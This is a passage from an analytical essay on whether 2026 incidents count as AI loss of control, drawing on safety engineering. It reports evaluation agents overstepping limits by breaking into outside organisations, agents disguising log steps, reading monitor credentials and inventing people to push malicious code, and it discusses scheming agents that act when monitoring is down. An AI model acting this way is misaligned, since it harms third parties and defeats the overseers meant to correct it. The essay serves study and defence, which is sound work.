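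OpenAI's second claim is that its current monitoring system, which it has expanded since July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system uses a model to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that the agent produces as it works. Before the incident, similar monitors covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but they didn't run on these evaluations.

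Both claims are plausible, because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about these behaviours, so the same incident is an easy test. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitors raise false alarms, and staff who receive too many false alarms tend to stop paying attention.

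Someone would also have had to act on the alert. A team had noticed the activity about 46 days before the break-in, and an automated alert had led responders to it 14 days before, so a page one day before would have come after two earlier warnings.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the apparent default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. The rule could still fail if staff dismiss accurate alerts as false positives, which could happen during a hacking test because they expect such tests to set off alerts. The company has also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. Those rules could help leaders learn of problems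 like the message board, which some people had seen but the leaders hadn't heard of.

### What others found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at the testing company Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing.

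Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found all three incidents within about a day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its transcripts for up to three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the true rate was probably higher. Anthropic later said that its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. It found these in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to any model deciding to break out.

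Anthropic had invested heavily in monitoring its training runs and internal coding agents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore monitored agents doing everyday work more closely than agents with fewer safeguards in hacking tests.

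The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident days after OpenAI's announcement. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of a cybersecurity test between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

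AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the network, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the activity was already in its fourth day. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from monitoring of the test itself. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. As at OpenAI, one agent left messages for others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

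The 8 per cent of runs affected at AISI can't be compared directly with Anthropic's one in 23,500. AISI ran a single hard challenge with open access, and much of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort. Anthropic searched a wide range of tests in which a model could have reached the internet.

### An unusual test or an ordinary failure?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It has a good case, because few organisations will ever run tens of thousands of agents at once on hacking tasks with safeguards off. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI also happened in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so none of these incidents shows how the same models behave in ordinary work such as accounting. OpenAI calls its own case a "warning shot", but whether it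 counts as loss of control in the AI safety sense depends on the severity scale used.

But the early signals don't fit this description. The first notes came from training on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet, and some of the forbidden internet access in May also happened during work unrelated to the July tests. The human failures could also have happened without advanced AI. One team apparently either didn't report what it had seen or reported it to people who didn't act on it. On-call staff found an explanation for an alert and let the run continue, and the people who handled the outage fixed the fault that had caused it. Knight Capital's staff also didn't act on the warnings they received, and its software was far simpler.

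The unusual test mostly explains how much damage the agents could do, but not why their activity continued from May to July. The evidence favours the more ordinary explanation that people saw separate signals and nobody connected them.

Hindsight probably makes this explanation look stronger than it is. OpenAI's report includes only the few signals that turned out to matter and gives no count of the other alerts its staff handled in those weeks. Failing to connect the signals was careless if there were ten alerts a week, but much easier to excuse if there were thousands. The number of alerts doesn't excuse OpenAI's response to the discovery on 5 July, because nobody had to connect it with anything else. Responders knew that someone or something had taken over a server that the agents used, and the damage was serious enough for them to rebuild it. OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days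 later.

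## Do these cases count as loss of control in AI safety research?

For several weeks in 2026 OpenAI couldn't see what its agents were doing together, and it stopped them only after they had broken into another company. This was a loss of organisational control, but researchers disagree about whether it also counts as loss of control in the AI safety sense. They disagree largely because some look at the damage, some at how the agents behaved, and others at how hard it would be for people to regain control.

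### Broad and narrow definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control narrowly, counting only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wholesaler's orphaned invoice agent is arguably outside anyone's control, but an administrator who found it could delete its account in a minute. Before the OpenAI incident, the report also concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

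The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models defines loss of control more broadly, to cover risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this definition covers things that already happen. Stix and colleagues give two examples. The coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

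They doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale, and neither example comes close to meeting those conditions. An American bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would be harder to read as excluding them. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes acting against an operator's instructions and operating beyond the intended scope, so a deleted database would seem to count.

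### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix and her co-authors at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to settle the matter by reviewing 130 works for descriptions of loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate what the outcome would cost.

They place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any harmful process it has already started. Harm can be irreversible without being persistent. If the invoice agent pays a supplier that has since gone bankrupt, the money can't be recovered, but there is no continuing harm to interrupt.

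The resulting scale has three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations, including everything AI systems had done by late 2025, shouldn't count as loss of control.

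That conclusion depends partly on who writes the scenarios, because people who describe AI disasters have little reason to describe small ones. The smallest of the 12 would cost about $30 billion. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the term, but weaker evidence of where the danger begins.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and her co-authors based this figure on a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and her co-authors chose the highest threshold available, and using the $100 million threshold instead would have lowered the line by a factor of ten.

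They also use the same dollar estimate for both axes, reasoning that harm that lasts longer generally costs more. They think this is close enough for their 12 scenarios. It works badly for an agent that does little damage but can't be removed for a year, because that agent would score low on persistence.

The paper still suggests that some contained deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for bounded or strict loss. Loss of control may also happen so gradually that nobody can identify when it happened, and the damage appears only later. A dollar threshold can't detect that kind of loss until it is well advanced.

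### Warning levels for behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades AI systems mainly on their behaviour and gives much less weight to the consequences. Its scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental breakdown of the mechanisms that keep a system under control. IST starts from a list of "indicators", which are worrying behaviours such as deception, manipulation, self-preservation and taking resources without authorisation. An "indication" is documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred in practice.

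IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) rates the OpenAI incident and those at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as Level 2. An incident reaches this level when it moves from a test environment into live systems and several indications point to the same indicator. Here the common indicator was unauthorised resource acquisition, because in each case agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

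IST found the AISI case the most concerning, although AISI saw no evidence of real-world harm. An agent invented people to press for approval of its malicious code, so the case combined deception and manipulation with unauthorised access. It would be the least important of the three incidents if they were ranked by economic damage.

The Level 2 rating is open to dispute because all three incidents began in tests. IST counts them as deployment incidents because the agents acted on real systems. A reader who takes "deployment" to mean ordinary commercial use would rate them lower. IST also notes that the agents seemed intent on completing their task, or on appearing to complete it, and weren't pursuing any broader goal.

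### Rogue deployments and orphaned agents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of something more specific, a "rogue deployment", which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR later investigated the OpenAI incident.

Read literally, this nearly describes the invoice agent, since nobody at the wholesaler knows that it is running or gave permission for it. But an analyst built the invoice agent, and it is still running because the company hasn't looked for it. METR was asking whether agents could start such a deployment themselves and keep it running despite a company's security and monitoring.

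Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it from them. That fits the orphaned agent very well but a rogue deployment only in part, because rogue agents would be using delegated access to do something nobody had asked them to do. An administrator who found an unfamiliar process with a valid key might not be able to tell at first which it was. Deleting the key would help distinguish them, since an orphaned agent would simply stop.

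### Could agents have started one in early 2026?

METR examined this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies could decide which of their non-public information appeared in the public report, but had no right to approve the report itself.

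METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each.

"Means" refers to the harm that agents were capable of. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, which a lasting rogue deployment would need.

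Motive is whether agents might attempt something harmful. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence of motive is therefore about cheating on tasks, which is quite different from wanting to run unsupervised.

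Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so reading their reasoning would probably reveal a plot. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

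METR describes several weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR needs good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell whether one was much worse than the rest.

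The July incident partly tests this assessment. Much as METR's findings on motive would suggest, the agents went to great lengths over tasks they couldn't otherwise complete. They also couldn't withstand a determined shutdown. But METR's reassurance applied to a company that was actively investigating or had made the shutdown a priority, and OpenAI did neither for most of the period from May to July.

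### The UN panel's reading of the OpenAI incident

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess AI's effects. The panel's first brief on a single subject, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), dealt with the OpenAI incident. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is close to the European wording and doesn't require that control be difficult to regain.

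Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, says people may lose control of an AI system when it has a misaligned goal, it can act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The panel does not forecast a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one. It also warns that halting these agents doesn't show that people could halt more capable ones.

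Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight, and they object that the panel treats it mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They fear that the panel's framing makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and distracts from ordinary legal liability.

The criticism of the brief's emphasis is fair, and the title supports it. But the panel did consider the corporate explanation. In its press release, it calls neglected cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, then raises the "more insidious" concern that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. OpenAI's account contains evidence for both. OpenAI staff left a route to the internet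 open and restarted the tests after finding a serious compromise, and the agents used that route after recognising that they probably shouldn't.

There is a way to keep the two explanations apart without choosing between them. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, counts an event as an escape when an agent's action has an effect outside the scope its operator approved. The chance of this at any given attempt is:

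chance of escape = chance that the agent tries something out of scope × chance that the environment lets it succeed

Halving either factor halves the result. Bouke examined 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the environment let an out-of-scope action take effect, and in 13, agents carried on when they could have stopped. Both happened in at least 11 incidents, since the two counts add up to 33. The count of 20 probably overstates how often environments fail, because an attempt that a firewall blocks seldom becomes a public incident.

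An agent's willingness to stop matters a great deal when its task is impossible. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and a 4 per cent chance of giving up at each attempt, and nothing else ends the run. It then has a 1 in 5 chance of escaping before it gives up. If it never gives up, it has a 63 per cent chance of escaping within 100 attempts and will escape eventually. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real chances would change from one attempt to the next, but they help to explain why OpenAI's combination of very persistent agents and probably impossible tasks was a bad one.

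### Four cases on five measures

Only two entries in the table below come directly from the organisations that made the measures. Stix and her co-authors call the deleted database a deviation, and IST puts the OpenAI incident at Level 2. The other entries apply the published criteria, and some are debatable. Knight Capital's router contained no AI, so its row treats the runaway orders as if an agent had sent them.

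| Case | Stix and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | IST | METR: rogue deployment? | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphaned invoice agent | Nothing until it does harm, then deviation | No | Level 0 | Fits the wording only | Arguably, while nobody knows it exists |
| Knight Capital | Deviation | No | Below Level 2 | No | Yes, for 45 minutes |
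| Deleted database | Deviation | No | Probably below Level 2 | No | Arguably, since the agent ignored its instructions |
| OpenAI incident | Probably deviation | No | Level 2 | Partly | Yes, until OpenAI stopped the runs |

None of the four cases is a catastrophe by any of the measures, but the measures give different results on almost everything else. Knight is the only case that comes near the $1.4 billion line. Its loss of $460 million was a little under half of the original $1 billion threshold, but more than four times the $100 million one. If Stix et al. had chosen the $100 million threshold, Knight, a software failure that involved no AI, would be the only one of the four clearly expensive enough to count.

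The OpenAI incident is the case whose importance depends most on whether we measure behaviour or damage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls it the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions (IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). That makes it important on any scale of behaviour, but the known damage, though serious for both companies, probably cost far less than $1.4 billion.

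"Deviation" is still an awkward label for the incident. A deviation is supposed to be simple to stop, but when OpenAI rebuilt a server in early July, the activity resumed within about a day of the restart. The incident was low in severity and moderately high in persistence, and a single dollar figure can't show both.

It also fits METR's definition only partly. OpenAI had launched the runs and knew they were going on, so the agents weren't running without human knowledge. But OpenAI's leaders didn't know that hundreds of the agents had organised a joint project, for which nobody had given permission. A definition based on whether people know about the agents can miss cases in which they don't know what the agents are doing.

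### Which property matters most

Severity matters to victims, but it is a poor measure of how controllable a system is, because it depends heavily on what happened to be within the system's reach. The agent in the AISI test failed because a maintainer rejected its code, and a less careful maintainer might have let the same behaviour do much more damage.

Reversibility has a similar problem as a test for loss of control, because an agent can make an irreversible mistake while people are still able to switch it off. Whether a mistake can be undone may also have little to do with the agent. Jason Lemkin got the deleted database back because Replit's software had saved an earlier state. Companies should still care whether they can undo an agent's mistakes, and the payments and copied files in these cases show that they often can't.

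How far an incident spreads looks more telling, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that crossed from one company to another. But the Drift theft reached hundreds of companies without an AI agent doing anything unusual. Wide spread is also much less dangerous when one organisation can stop everything at once, and Salesloft ended much of the Drift theft by cancelling the tokens centrally.

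A system's resistance to correction is a stronger criterion, because it determines whether people can limit the other three. If people can stop a system when they decide to, they limit the damage to what it did before they noticed. Otherwise, the damage may become more severe, spread further and get harder to undo for as long as the system runs. The narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report* also depends on how hard it is to regain control.

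None of the four cases shows much resistance of this kind. The invoice agent would offer none. Knight's router didn't hinder the staff, who took 45 minutes to stop it because they couldn't find the cause. Lemkin's agent ignored instructions and gave him false information about recovery, but it didn't prevent the rollback. OpenAI's agents resisted most. Some disguised steps in their records, others read the monitoring tool's credentials, and agents in the restarted runs built a new message board after the old one had gone. But OpenAI itself had restarted those runs, and the activity ended once its staff halted them.

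Control can be hard to regain even when the system doesn't resist. Two of the 12 scenarios that Stix and her co-authors plotted are engineered pandemics, in which switching off the AI system would do nothing to stop the disease. Stix and her co-authors also allow for loss of control through malfunction, without misalignment. A company might be unable to switch off an obedient agent because its payroll depends on the agent. How bad a loss of control is therefore depends more on how hard the harm is to stop than on whether the system resists. Resistance matters for a narrower reason: ordinary software doesn't resist, and the usual remedies only work if the system doesn't.

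People also have to notice a problem before they can find out whether a system resists. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. In all four cases, the people in charge spent more time lacking the facts or not acting on them than overcoming anything the software did to stay running. An invoice agent that started running again after an administrator had deleted its account would be a different kind of problem, even if it had never paid an incorrect bill.

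## When does a small failure warn of a large one?

Stix and her co-authors suggested that some contained failures may be early warnings of severe ones, but it is hard to tell which. If the wholesaler's invoice agent pays a supplier twice, that may be a sign of a much worse failure to come, or it may be a minor fault that recurs without leading to anything worse. Safety engineers in factories, refineries and nuclear plants have argued about this problem for nearly a century, and their best-known early answer was mostly wrong.

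### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 industrial accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw this as a triangle, and many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. If that were true of AI agents, a company could prevent disasters by fixing its agents' most common mistakes.

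Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the data behind the ratio and found only Heinrich's own books. The 1931 edition attributed all 330 accidents to the same cause. Later editions dropped that claim, and by the third the accidents were "of the same kind and involving the same person", with no explanation for the change. The ratio can't hold for many falls. A builder who steps backwards through an opening on the tenth floor doesn't have the ten-in-eleven chance of escaping unhurt that it implies. Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so his ratio gives little information about deaths.

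American insurance data show a similar pattern. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of injury claims worth more than $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as the number worth less than $2,000. Manuele explains that many serious accidents have several interacting causes that rarely appear in the records of more frequent accidents. He makes an exception for work that involves a lot of energy, such as driving heavy vehicles, where a run of minor accidents may well predict a serious one.

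Some evidence does support Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) covered more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a fatal one. But the study tested only whether the triangle exists, not whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. Heinrich and his critics could both be right, because a badly run workplace probably has more accidents of every kind. Its minor accidents would then be a sign of bad management even if none of them could have killed anyone, but preventing only those accidents may leave the causes of the fatal ones in place.

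### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

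The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that a very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the refinery's safety. Companies at the time relied on figures for accidents such as slips, trips and falls. Holding the handrail reduces falls, but it does not affect whether the alarms on a tower work.

BP had better warnings. In the years before the explosion, the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. Each release repeated part of the sequence that killed people in 2005, and presumably only a spark or people nearby were missing.

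The oil industry later changed which safety indicators it tracks. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes a 2010 industry standard with separate indicators for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP also began tracking leaks, fires and overdue inspections.

Most surveys of agent incidents are closer to the old injury rate. They count a misdirected email and a stolen customer database as one incident each, so a company could improve its figure by preventing only the emails. An agent that gets into a system it shouldn't be able to reach is more like a release from the stack, even if it does nothing there.

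### How nuclear regulators calculate it

*The Accident Precursors Project* (US National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines precursors broadly, as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. After an accident, almost anything that went wrong beforehand might fit this definition. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) defines them more strictly, as events that must occur for an accident to happen. *A Note on Definitions* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines a near miss as a case in which one or more precursors occurred but another did not.

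The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned this idea into a calculation with its accident sequence precursor programme, which it started in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts take an event as given, however unlikely it was, and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail and the reactor core would be damaged.

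If an event required the safety systems to respond, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken or switched off but wasn't needed during that time, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage until the equipment was back in service.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and as a "significant" one at one in 1,000. The lowest threshold can be higher for events that shut down the reactor, so that simple shutdowns in which all safety equipment works don't count as precursors.

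An event can pass these thresholds without damaging the core. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant had cracks and other damage at the top of its reactor vessel and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC estimated that these problems raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The highest estimate comes from an earlier fire at the Browns Ferry plant, where workers prevented core damage with improvised repairs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC later estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39 per cent chance of damaging the core.

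The analysts also look for failures that overlapped in time. Suppose a plant's emergency generator fails its monthly test, and they conclude that it hadn't worked since it last passed. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working emergency generator on those days, although nobody knew it at the time. A company that finds its agent monitoring has been broken for three weeks could similarly check which other safeguards were off during those weeks.

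The NRC has advantages that no company or regulator has for AI agents. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the law requires plants to report such events, that inspectors work on site, and that compliance is almost complete. For its first report, published in 1982, the programme searched about 19,400 event reports and identified 169 precursors. Sattison also thinks that such a programme needs mature models of how accidents develop. The National Academy of Engineering warns that it may be impossible to define a precursor precisely for a new technology. Companies can borrow the structure of the calculation, but any probabilities they put into it for agents will be rough guesses.

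### Two barriers with a shared weakness

In an invented example, a forged email occasionally leads a wholesaler's invoice agent to approve a false bill. Two other AI agents check the bill before any money leaves. One reviews the approval, and the other compares the bank details with the supplier's contract. Each misses one false bill in ten.

If the two checks fail independently, both will miss one bill in a hundred. But suppose they share a weakness, so that the second check misses half of the bills the first one misses.

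| | Chance that a false bill gets paid | Chance of at least one payment in 20 false bills |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% |
| Shared weakness | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% | 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% |

Running both checks on the same language model could create such a weakness, because wording that misleads the model in one check will often mislead it in the other. Shared credentials could do the same, because anyone who steals a key to the settings of both checks can switch both off. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the tool that monitored them, so one leak exposed both the systems they were attacking and a barrier meant to protect those systems.

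Making checks more independent can help more than making them more accurate. If the two checks kept their shared weakness, the wholesaler would have to cut the first check's failure rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent to bring the combined rate back to 1 per cent. It might get the same result by replacing the second check with a phone call to the supplier, if the caller misses no more than one false bill in ten and isn't fooled by the same things as the model.

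The 20 false bills may not be independent either. Bouke gives limits for many agents running at once that also apply here. If each bill has a 1 per cent chance of being paid, the chance that at least one is paid lies between 1 and 20 per cent. At the lower limit, the checks catch either all the bills or none. A loss is then much less likely, but when it happens the wholesaler pays all 20.

A company can use its own records to look for a shared weakness. The National Academy of Engineering points out that linked failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Out of 200 false bills, two should get past both checks if the checks are independent, and ten if they have the weakness in the table. To make this comparison, the wholesaler has to record the bills that the checks caught as well as those that got through. According to Bouke, few tests of agents make the equivalent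 distinction between attempts that a barrier blocked and attempts it allowed.

### When a safe outcome looks like proof

People can notice a precursor and draw the wrong conclusion from it because nothing bad followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

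Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but the documents showed that NASA had followed its own decision procedures. Its engineers knew about a problem with the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, but could examine them only after each flight. They would work out what had gone wrong and fix it, and the shuttle would return safely the next time. NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, and judged each new sign of trouble against what it had already accepted. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

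Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It happened again with debris that struck the shuttle during launch. NASA's managers had seen such strikes on many missions and knew they could be serious. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how complacency grew anyway, until a strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

The invoice example shows why a run of safe outcomes is weak evidence of safety. If each false bill has a 1 per cent chance of getting paid, the wholesaler has a 90 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the wholesaler still has a 60 per cent chance of catching all ten. A finance director who has seen ten false bills caught in a row therefore can't tell whether the risk per bill is 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

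### Accidents that nobody listed

The barrier calculation works only for accidents that somebody has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems nobody can think of them all. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene, so small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, and he warned that extra safety devices can add to the problem by making the system more complicated.

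OpenAI's shared software store fits this description fairly well, since nobody had planned for agents to turn it into a message board. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because if a complex system has run for decades without a disaster, a supporter can always reply that the disaster hasn't happened yet. The theory also gives managers little idea of which combination to look for. Sattison suggests, more practically, that when analysts can't fit an event into any accident sequence they know, their model may be incomplete, so a strange event deserves attention even if it did no harm.

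Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when the people and devices responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts using her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), map who controls what and what information they get back, then look for commands that would be dangerous if missing, wrong or late.

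*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. One danger it identifies is a stop command that arrives after the agent has done the damage, because approval took too long or the warning was waiting in a queue. The monitor and the off switch both work in this case, but they act too late to prevent the damage, so their failure rate in the calculation should be 100 per cent. The delay is realistic, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's work only after a session ends, by which time a colleague may have accepted the code.

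Another of their methods is to look for ordinary variations that add up to a hazard. In the imaginary company, one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never reveal a problem and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards. This resembles the drift that Vaughan described, and it gives the safeguards a shared weakness even if they use different models and keys. Switching to a new model can have the same effect immediately if the company set up its monitors for the old one.

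Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used a language model to suggest some of the hazards. They did not confirm that any of these patterns occur at a real company, so their results are best treated as a list of possible hazards to investigate.

### What if the system is waiting?

All these methods assume that failures happen more or less by accident. A capable AI system with aims of its own might realise that people would correct it if it misbehaved early, and so behave well until it could achieve those aims. AI safety researchers call this scheming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops behaving well a "treacherous turn". Until then, the system would produce no small failures to learn from, and its record would look the same as a safe system's.

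Deliberate misbehaviour would also invalidate the barrier calculation. If a company's monitoring is down for one hour in every hundred, an agent that makes mistakes at random will make about 1 per cent of them in those hours. But an agent that can tell when the monitoring is down and acts only then will never be caught by it, so the rate at which monitoring misses ordinary mistakes doesn't predict how often it will miss deliberate attempts.

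The safety methods' limits reflect this problem. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method for studying ordinary variation assumes nobody is trying to evade the controls. Bouke adds that if agents hide their attempts, any rate calculated from the logs will be too low.

The best reply is that a scheming system would still need an opportunity, and people can look for opportunities without knowing what the system wants. A company that checks can find unwatched accounts, keys that grant too much access and broken monitors, however well its agents behave. Fixing these reduces what any system could do, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular system is waiting for an opportunity. A more capable system might also find one that people had missed.

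Companies can test their safeguards regularly, just as nuclear plants test their generators every month. In a control evaluation, one team tries to get an AI system past the safeguards while another tries to stop it. This lets companies measure how often the safeguards fail against deliberate attempts without waiting for a real one. But the result depends on the attacking team's skill, and a future system may be better at getting past safeguards than the people and models that stand in for it.

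Some researchers also expect AI agents to scheme clumsily before they can scheme well, so people would catch some early attempts. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth supports this for the models of early 2026, but it is weak evidence about later ones. If developers trained models against every attempt they caught, the only attempts left might be those they couldn't detect.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. A company can't conclude from a lack of warnings that a capable system is safe. But the warnings that do appear are no less useful, because a barrier that failed to stop an accidental mistake would probably also fail to stop a deliberate attempt to get past it.

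### A test for agent incidents

Whether an incident is a precursor depends on which larger accident we have in mind. These four questions combine the NRC's method with the lessons about shared weaknesses and late commands:

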